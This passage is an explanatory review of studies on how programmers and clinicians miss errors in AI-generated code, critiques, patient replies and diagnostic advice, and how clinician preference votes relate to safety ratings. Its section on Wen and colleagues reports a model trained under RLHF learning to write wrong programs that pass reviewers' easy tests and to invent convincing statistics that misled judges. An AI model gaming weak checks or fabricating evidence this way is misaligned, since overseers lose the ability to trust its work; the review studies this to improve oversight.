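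The two studies gave reviewers very different instructions. Si and colleagues encouraged reviewers to search for related work but did not require it. Their form asked reviewers who gave a low novelty score to name similar papers, while a high score needed only a short justification. Giving a low score therefore took more work. Reviewers linked to earlier papers to dispute a proposal's novelty in 80 of the 298 reviews.

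Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to start by assuming that a source existed. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document, about twice as long as the average review in the first study. The instruction was probably one reason, but it wasn't the only difference between the studies. For the new proposals, the experts could also choose the three out of five that best matched their expertise. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to two groups, give both groups the same human and model proposals, and tell only one group to presume plagiarism.

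Telling experts to look for copied ideas can also lead them to make false accusations. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in a program, where people who expect bugs find more of them and can then confirm that they are real. Copied ideas are harder to confirm because there is no test to run. When Gupta and Pruthi consulted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, those researchers lowered the experts' plagiarism scores by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in another 22%.

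## Errors that experienced programmers and doctors let through

Errors in programming and medicine are less a matter of opinion than the novelty of a research idea, so researchers can plant errors and count how many an expert misses. Few of these studies can establish whether the style of an answer caused the expert to miss them.

### OpenAI's planted bugs

The best-known count of missed errors comes from OpenAI, which wanted to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in another model's output. They compared its reviews of short Python programs with reviews by contractors who also worked on ChatGPT's training.

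The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

Contractors planted bugs by editing programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then checked the bug against a critique model three times, and if the model found it every time, they had to make it harder to spot. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

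One published example is a Python function that should make a list of n empty lists. The original code creates n separate lists, but the edited version repeats one empty list n times, so all n entries refer to the same list. If a program makes three shopping lists this way and adds milk to the first, milk appears on all three. The edited line is shorter than the original, and printing its result shows three empty lists, as expected. To catch the bug, a reviewer has to know how Python repeats a list, or test what happens after changing one of the entries.

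Contractors then read four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the planted bug and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed the bug out. McAleese and colleagues chose this method partly because simple preferences between critiques depend on style. Raters agreed with one another more when they had the bug's description, which gave them something definite to look for.

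CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' by a wide margin on planted bugs, and in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The test somewhat favoured CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on bugs that contractors had planted in the same way. The researchers also accept that some people could surely have beaten the models.

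McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and gave three main reasons for the missed bugs. Most importantly, the contractors made few comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers believe these reasons explain most of the gap between the contractors and the models.

That leaves little for surface appearance to explain on its own, but appearance may be one reason the reviews were short. Code with tidy names and helpful comments can look finished, so a reviewer may stop checking sooner. The study did not compare neat and messy code containing the same bug, so it cannot show whether this happened.

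A user asked ChatGPT for a function that would open only files in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", and a comment above that line described it as a check that the file was in the safe folder. But the path of a file in a folder called "/safedir_old" starts the same way, so the program would open that file too. A reviewer who trusted the comment could easily miss the problem.

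### Answers that had been rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review a large sample of ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

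The two figures cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critiques made people four times as good at finding faults. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. The benefit of the critiques therefore depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged 250 out of 1,000, people with critiques would have found serious faults in 60 (24% of 250). That is 6% of the thousand, the same as people without critiques. If it flagged 500, they would have found 120, or twice as many.

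Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism that was wrong. Still, both figures show that an answer one contractor rated "flawless" could contain errors, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on these ratings.

### Invented bugs

CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors', though fewer than ordinary ChatGPT's. Part of the models' advantage came from making more claims, which raises the chance of including the real bug but also of including an imaginary one.

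McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms. They generated candidate critiques for each program, scored them with a reward model, and added a bonus for each passage of code that a critique discussed. A larger bonus led to critiques that caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

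Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than critiques by contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. On planted bugs, however, they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing invented bugs.

### Programs that pass the tests people write

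Training can also make a model's mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write programs for difficult puzzles, then compared how well people could judge its work before and after training.

The judges were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, so the results are weak evidence about professionals. All had experience with Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. They had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct answers.

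In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that such judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To approximate human approval, they therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, about 34 on average.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although hardly any more were correct. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions about long texts, with 35 freelancers hired through Upwork. They had three minutes per question. The table shows both experiments, and its false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

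| Task | What the training rewarded | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

After the training, the students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. With so few people, the increase in mistakes was only just statistically significant.

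The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the newly trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. But the newly trained model's program passed every test a student tried, while the original model's failed the first test the student wrote.

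People approved these programs even though they looked worse, so attractive presentation can't explain the result. Passing tests is evidence that a program works, but only weak evidence when the tests are few and easy and the model's training rewarded passing easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

Presentation probably mattered more in the reading experiment. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge who accepted a wrong answer mentioned the argument's statistics, which the model had made up. These judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the questions did not require professional knowledge.

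### How professionals review code

Professional developers also miss many planted faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, averaging 11.4 years of programming experience, review small programs with planted faults that ranged from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers who worked unaided found a median of 50% of the faults.

Developers who started from a review by GPT-4 also found a median of 50% of the planted faults. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added few that it had missed. They kept most of its comments (7.1 out of 8.8 on average) and tended to focus on the lines it had discussed. In total, developers with GPT-4's help commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those without it.

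GPT-4's review led developers to report more problems overall, but most of the extra ones were minor. One serious fault that GPT-4 missed was in a program that was meant to convert numbers to base 16 but used base 8. The review also didn't save the developers time or make them more confident.

What the review covered seems to have swayed these developers. A list of plausible comments can give the impression that someone has already searched the whole program, even if the list is incomplete. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

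Developers may also read code differently when they know a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label alone would change how people review code. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied the labels between participants.

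Participants looked at labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. Although the files contained planted faults, the researchers did not score how many each participant found. The extra time may have helped participants catch errors, or they may just have spent it wondering whether to trust the tool.

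### Faulty drafts of replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor can edit the draft or send it as it is. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts, in a simulation that PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors:

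- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and on average a doctor missed about two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it and still left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore not a sure sign that a doctor has checked its medical content.

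Two of the errors were failures to recognise an emergency. The reply about the sick child gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, which might have been fine for another child. To see the problem, the doctor had to go back to the patient's message and think of a different diagnosis. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, similarly suggests that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

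Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, 75% said they were empathetic and 75% said they were safe to use. The kind, fluent writing may have made the doctors less suspicious, but Biro and colleagues did not test plainer drafts with the same errors. They also did not have doctors answer the messages without drafts, so it is unclear how many would have missed the blood clot on their own.

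The researchers suggest several other explanations, including tiredness and a habit of trusting automated tools. Because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, the doctors may have become less watchful. The task may also have mattered, since the doctors in the Hannover study had to report factual errors and found many.

### Drafts that clinicians reject or rewrite

In everyday practice, clinicians often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used AI drafts 19.4% of the time. Changes to the model's instructions had helped raise the figure from 12% to 20%. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The Reddit study would suggest the opposite preference among physicians, because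 the professionals in it mostly chose ChatGPT's much longer answers. People may care more about brevity when they have to send a reply under their own name than when they only have to rate it.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern more widely. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

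A study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a large rural health system found that AI drafts often differed from what clinicians would write. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. The doctor deleted this and asked if she might be pregnant.

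That doctor noticed the kind of omission that most of Biro's doctors missed. But low use and heavy editing don't measure how often clinicians catch errors, because clinicians may ignore a draft that is too long or rewrite it to sound more like themselves. If doctors used only 20 of 100 drafts and missed two thirds of the errors in those 20, use would be low, but patients would still receive wrong advice. To find out how many errors get through, researchers would need to check the medical accuracy of the messages clinicians send.

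Human review can work well when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can compare a dictated note with what the doctor said, but a doctor checking a reply to a patient has no such original and has to work out the right answer independently.

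### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Doctors can also make mistakes when they write the answer themselves and a model only offers advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

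Doctors who received the faulty advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice contained errors for three of the six patients. If those errors lowered scores only for those three, the gap for them would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably even larger.

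The trial had no group of doctors without advice, so part of the gap could be the benefit of good advice that only one group received. The faulty advice may have made doctors perform worse than they would have alone, or it may have failed to help them.

Both groups in the trial read fluent text from the same model, so the trial measured the effect of wrong content. Fluency may have had little to do with that effect, although NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice that contained no prose. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and for each one saw a rating they believed came from a new AI system. The system's first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists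 a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A bare number from a trusted source was enough to mislead them. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors still more likely to accept wrong advice, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

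The effect may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared reports for some doctors before consultations. A statistical classifier could hardly tell these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors who received no report, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

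### How much newer critique models help

Critique models have improved a great deal since CriticGPT, which reviewed only short pieces of code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models on 1,000 changes to real open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people noticed the rest only afterwards.

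The best system, built on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people noticed only later, counting its five most important comments on each change. The 64.2% is more encouraging because the project's own reviewers had missed those bugs. Together, the human reviewers and the model would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, assuming the reviewers still found everything they had found on their own. But they might miss some of those bugs if they read the model's comments first, since the developers in Tufano's study concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had discussed.

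The benchmark also did not measure false alarms. The models did worse on two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower success with somewhat older models such as GPT-5.2. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. The bugs and scoring methods also differed, so model progress alone does not explain the gap between the two studies. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, yet the language models that scored the reviews rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewing tool because its comments seemed helpful could end up with one that rarely finds the main problem.

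Wrong programs that pass the obvious tests misled Wen's students, and even recent models have trouble catching them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed fixes to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 fixes had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted 45% of the wrong fixes at the highest of three effort settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 78% of them at the lowest setting.

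Reviewers rejected correct fixes fairly rarely, 27 times in 315 reviews (about 9%) across all models and settings. Accepting some of the wrong fixes may not have been a mistake, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the stricter test may have checked for something the original bug report did not ask for.

Critique models can also help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 while diagnosing six fictional patients. The advice contained serious planted errors for three of the patients. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. The score averaged accuracy ratings from three other language models.

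Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the ratings of individual answers helped more. The traffic light is also a cue itself, and if all three models missed the same error, a green light could make a doctor less likely to notice it.

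## Clinicians' preferences set against their own safety ratings

Elhassan and colleagues asked clinicians to choose between two answers and rate the safety of each, so they could compare every choice with the same person's safety ratings. This differs from the usual method, in which researchers plant errors and count how many the experts miss. They concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, and that surface features explain slightly more of those preferences than safety does. The first conclusion holds in a limited sense, but the evidence for the second is weak.

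### The votes and the ratings

The data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform run by clinicians. Clinicians see two answers to a clinical question without the models' names, choose the better one, and rate the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, −1 means it could mislead or leaves out something important, and +2 means it is strong. Elhassan and colleagues count any score of −1 or below as a failure.

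By August 2026, at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries had cast 26,804 votes on 13 models. An earlier version of the analysis, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes. The later data presumably include most of those votes, so the two versions are not independent evidence.

CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, has already used this kind of data to adapt a medical model with 70 billion parameters, collecting more than 12,500 evaluations from 241 of its clinicians through MOOVE.

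### How often a vote contradicts the voter's own scores

Elhassan and colleagues define the safety contradiction rate as the share of votes in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one on a safety criterion. The safety non-informativeness rate includes both these votes and ties.

Suppose a clinician prefers answer A to answer B. If the clinician gave A +1 for harmlessness and B +2, the vote is a contradiction and counts towards both rates. If both answers got +2, it counts only towards the non-informativeness rate. If A got +2 and B got +1, it counts towards neither.

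The rates come from 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total. Roughly 3,800 of these also had scores for clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty. The table separates ties from contradictions.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Same score | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
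| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

For harmlessness, the non-informativeness rate is 46.0%, the sum of 4.0% and 42.0% for ties, where clinicians rated both answers equally safe. Elhassan and colleagues treat this rate as a sign that preference often fails to track safety. But a clinician cannot choose the safer answer in a tie, so the rate could not have been lower than 42.0%.

Clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores in 58.0% of votes. In 93% of those cases (54.0% of all votes), they chose the answer they had rated as safer. Their votes contradicted their harmlessness scores 4.0% of the time, compared with about 29% if they had voted at random. When accuracy scores differed, they chose the answer they had rated as more accurate 97% of the time.

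Some of the contradictions may also have been sensible, since a clinician might prefer an answer with the right diagnosis and a slightly careless remark about side effects to a harmless answer with the wrong diagnosis. Others may have been mistakes in filling out the form.

In 19.8% of the votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. Style could have decided these votes, but so could relevance or how easily a colleague could act on the answer. If two answers are equally safe and accurate, choosing the clearer one is reasonable.

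### Why the close agreement may be misleading

The same person gave both the scores and the vote, so one may have influenced the other. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) had specialists choose an answer first and rate it afterwards. A clinician who has just chosen an answer may score it generously on everything, including safety. If this happened on MOOVE, the true contradiction rate would be higher than 4.0%.

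Another analysis of MOOVE ratings fits this explanation. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, compared the scores that clinicians gave to chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers scored higher on all nine criteria:

| Criterion | Average lead of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Relevance and completeness | 1.05 |
| Clarity | 0.87 |
| Alignment with guidelines | 0.84 |
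| Logical reasoning | 0.77 |
| Harmlessness | 0.76 |
| Contextual awareness | 0.74 |
| Question comprehension | 0.68 |
| Communication | 0.66 |
| Fairness | 0.48 |

Answers could lead on every criterion because of a halo effect or because they really are better all round. Either a halo effect or a real difference in overall quality could also explain why Elhassan and colleagues found that answers with poor scores for accuracy or harmlessness tended to score poorly for reasoning and for handling uncertainty.

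Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers. The answers it chose scored 0.22 to 0.32 points higher than the others on seven of the criteria, but only 0.03 higher on harmlessness and fairness. The researchers conclude that the model was worse than clinicians at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. This is plausible because clinicians know which mistakes hurt patients. But the answers clinicians chose had a much larger lead on harmlessness, part of which could be a halo effect, and comparing clinicians with a model cannot show how much.

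A larger problem is that both rates reflect only the dangers the clinician noticed. Suppose a confident, well-organised answer recommends twice the safe dose, and the clinician misses the mistake, rates the answer +2 for harmlessness and chooses it. The vote matches the safety score, but both are wrong. A low contradiction rate therefore does not show that style rarely hides errors. To test that, researchers would need safety scores from other clinicians who had time to check the answers, or answers with known errors.

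### How a less safe model can win without any bias

Clinicians' preferences can be a poor guide to safety even when every vote is reasonable. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. On 90 of them, both answers are safe, and clinicians choose A's because it is clearer. On the other 10, A's answer is dangerous and B's is safe, so they choose B's. Model A wins 90% of the votes even though 10% of its answers are dangerous and none of B's are.

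None of these votes contradicts a safety score, but the ranking is misleading because a vote records which answer was better and not by how much. A win for a slightly clearer explanation counts as much as a win for avoiding a dangerous mistake. This would be true even if clinicians never put style ahead of safety. This flaw supports Elhassan and colleagues' advice that evaluators report failure rates directly instead of treating the most popular model as the safest.

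A vote also doesn't show whether the winning answer was good enough. If a clinician scores two answers −1 and −2 for harmlessness, choosing the first is consistent with those scores, but that answer still counts as a failure.

### What the regressions compare

Elhassan and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to find out what the votes depended on, predicting each choice from differences between the two answers. One regression used the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness. Another used the surface signal, the researchers' term for length together with the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. A third used all the features.

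They measured how well each one predicted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(baseline)

Here L(model) is the probability that the regression assigns to the votes the clinicians cast, and L(baseline) is the probability without any of the features. The result is 0 if the features do not help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. Since this scale is not intuitive, the last column below converts the result into the typical probability that the regression gave to the answer the clinician chose, assuming the baseline is a coin toss.

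| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

The surface features predicted the votes slightly better than safety did. The two overlap a great deal, but Elhassan and colleagues also express the results as shares, 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface features, which makes them look like separate influences.

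Adding the other features to safety raises the pseudo-R² by 0.731 − 0.551 = 0.180, nearly all of it due to the surface features. Adding safety to the surface features raises it by 0.731 − 0.588 = 0.143. Either group alone could supply the remaining 0.408, more than half of the total. These differences are only a rough guide, because a pseudo-R² does not divide neatly into parts, but they suggest that safe answers were usually also clear and complete, or at least that clinicians scored them that way.

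Refusals and advice to seek further care explained almost none of the clinicians' votes (pseudo-R² of 0.0002). Elhassan and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians were not biased for or against cautious behaviour. But the models rarely refused or gave such advice, so these behaviours could explain few votes even if clinicians cared about them a lot.

### Whether the surface features are superficial

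Of the three features in the surface group, only length can be measured directly from the text. Clarity and completeness are clinicians' judgements, and completeness is often a matter of substance. An answer about chest pain that doesn't say when to call an ambulance is both incomplete and less safe. Clarity can also affect safety, since a vague instruction could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose.

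Completeness may also account for much of the group's predictive power. In the ratings that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues analysed, relevance and completeness differed most between chosen and rejected answers. The regression cannot show whether the chosen answers covered more or only looked as if they did. The padded peer reviews show that length can make a text seem more thorough, but the clinicians may have been rewarding useful detail.

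The group also leaves out layout, although bold text had the largest weight of any style feature among clinicians on MedArena. A better test would compare safety with length and formatting alone, using safety scores from clinicians who did not vote. Otherwise, clinicians could score the response they preferred higher on everything (a halo effect), which would make each score appear to explain the vote.

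Elhassan and colleagues repeated the regressions for six groups of votes, mostly single specialties. The surface share ranged from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. The researchers conclude that expert knowledge does not weaken the "fluency trap". But all the voters were clinicians, so the study cannot show whether lay people would have judged the same answers differently. The six groups contain only about 2,000 of the votes, and all had a higher surface share than the votes as a whole, so the remaining votes may have depended more on safety.

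### Models that answered different questions

The model clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its answers, while their second choice, a more cautious model, failed in 7.2%. Since the cautious model ranked so high, this comparison does not show that clinicians disliked safe models. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between preference and harm failures works out at about −0.06, so the two were almost unrelated. One of the paper's charts gives a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't match the table.

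The failure rates are also hard to compare because the models did not all answer the same questions. Each specialty chose models that suited its work, and models that can process images were given difficult image cases more often. About 11.5% of the contributions involved images such as X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

The difficulty of the questions varied enormously:

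| Specialty | Answers rated | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, ECGs | 1,226 | 86.9% | 24.4% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 36.2% | 31.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

A hypothetical model that failed on harmlessness at the rates for ECG and reproductive health questions would have very different overall failure rates depending on the mix of the two. If a tenth of the questions were about ECGs and the rest about reproductive health, 3.7% of its answers would fail. With an even split, 12.9% would fail. That difference of 9.2 percentage points is almost as large as the one between 18.0% and 7.2%, though it involves only one model.

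Difficulty also varied within specialties. Answers about infectious diseases averaged 1.58 for harmlessness when the question had 57 words or fewer, and −0.19 when it had more than 114.

Preference scores are less affected by this problem because each vote compares two answers to the same question, so a hard question is hard for both models. A model that reads ECGs badly, but less badly than its rivals, could win most of its votes and still have a high failure rate. Preference scores and safety ratings would then diverge across models even if clinicians always chose the safer answer.

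Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their results for each model are descriptive and not a controlled comparison. Their finding about specialties is more useful. They call areas with high failure rates "no-go zones" that an overall average would hide. A hospital choosing a model for its cardiologists would want to know about the ECG results, but to compare models fairly, it would need to test them all on the same ECGs.

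### Long answers and accuracy

Elhassan and colleagues also compared short and long answers. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among long answers, the correlation was 0.01. For harmlessness, it fell from 0.25 to −0.14. Long answers also failed about twice as often:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on accuracy | 24.1% | 49.6% |
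| Failed on harmlessness | 22.6% | 49.7% |
| Correlation of preference with accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of preference with harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |

One would expect this if clinicians could check short answers but relied on general impressions of long ones. It is the paper's most suggestive evidence that length itself interferes with expert judgement.

These correlations are very uncertain, however, because they compare only 12 or 13 models, not individual answers. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62 and −0.6 to 0.6 for 0.01. Intervals this wide cannot rule out that preference tracked accuracy equally well for short and long answers.

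Long answers may also have come from harder questions. When Elhassan and colleagues split the data by question length instead, accuracy failures rose from 23.7% for short questions to 38.7% for long ones. The mix of models and specialties may also have changed. If clinicians found the cases harder, they would have had more trouble judging an answer of any length.

Parts of the analysis also appear to have used different answers or definitions. The failure rates for short and long answers are both higher than the rate for any single model in the main table, which would be impossible if they covered the same answers in the same way. Advice to seek further care appeared in 1.1% to 1.4% of answers in the split by question length, but in 5.1% to 7.5% in the split by answer length. Until someone explains these differences, the exact percentages are less reliable than the large number of votes suggests.

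### A ranking that lets safety scores overrule votes

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry ranking. When a clinician's vote contradicts their own scores for harmlessness or accuracy, the adjustment gives the win to the other answer. For example, if a clinician chose A but scored A −1 and B +1 for harmlessness, the vote counts as a win for B. The researchers then recalculated the models' strengths from the corrected votes.

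The adjustment moved several cautious models up the ranking and moved down some that clinicians had found persuasive. Yet contradictions on harmlessness and accuracy made up 4.0% and 2.1% of the votes with ratings, so the procedure could reverse at most about 6% of them. A few reversals can change the order of two close models. If one model beats another by 52 votes to 48 and the adjustment reverses three of its wins, it loses by 49 to 51. But models that close were hardly distinguishable before the adjustment, so a change of order may not mean much.

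The method assumes that a clinician's scores are more trustworthy than the same clinician's vote. This is reasonable if the vote was a quick reaction and the scores came from careful checking, but not if the clinician filled in the scores hastily afterwards. The method also assumes that a lower safety score should outweigh every other advantage, even when the difference is one point and both answers are safe. And it needs a rule for votes where the chosen answer is more accurate but less harmless.

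Ties are a bigger limitation. The adjustment does not change the 42.0% of votes in which both answers had the same harmlessness score, so clarity, length or layout can still decide them. It also would not help in the earlier example of 100 questions. Clinicians had already rejected all of A's dangerous answers, so there would be no votes to reverse, and A would stay in first place with 90% of the votes.

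### Rating criteria separately

Reporting failure rates next to preferences would reveal the problem in that example, because A would have a failure rate of 10% and B a rate of 0%. A hospital could set a maximum failure rate and then use preferences to choose among the models that meet it. Clarity could then influence the choice without making up for dangerous advice.

Separate ratings can also show what is wrong with a model. In Klug and colleagues' study, eight intensive care specialists rated answers from Meditron-3, a medical model, on a 5-point scale. It averaged 4.10 for communication and clarity, but only 3.33 for following guidelines and 3.06 for relevance and completeness. The specialists thought the answers were better written than their content deserved, which a single preference between two of the model's answers would not have shown.

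Experts may also agree more when the question is specific. The specialists' votes had a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a similar average among 204 MOOVE raters, 0.32 with ties included and 0.54 without them. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians judged safety and overall preference separately, and they agreed with one another more about safety than about preference.

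In MOOVE, clinicians agreed most on criteria such as fairness and contextual awareness, moderately on harmlessness, and less on accuracy. The specialists in the glucose study also agreed less about accuracy than about empathy. Scoring accuracy separately therefore does not guarantee a reliable score, and an evaluation may need several clinicians to check each answer.

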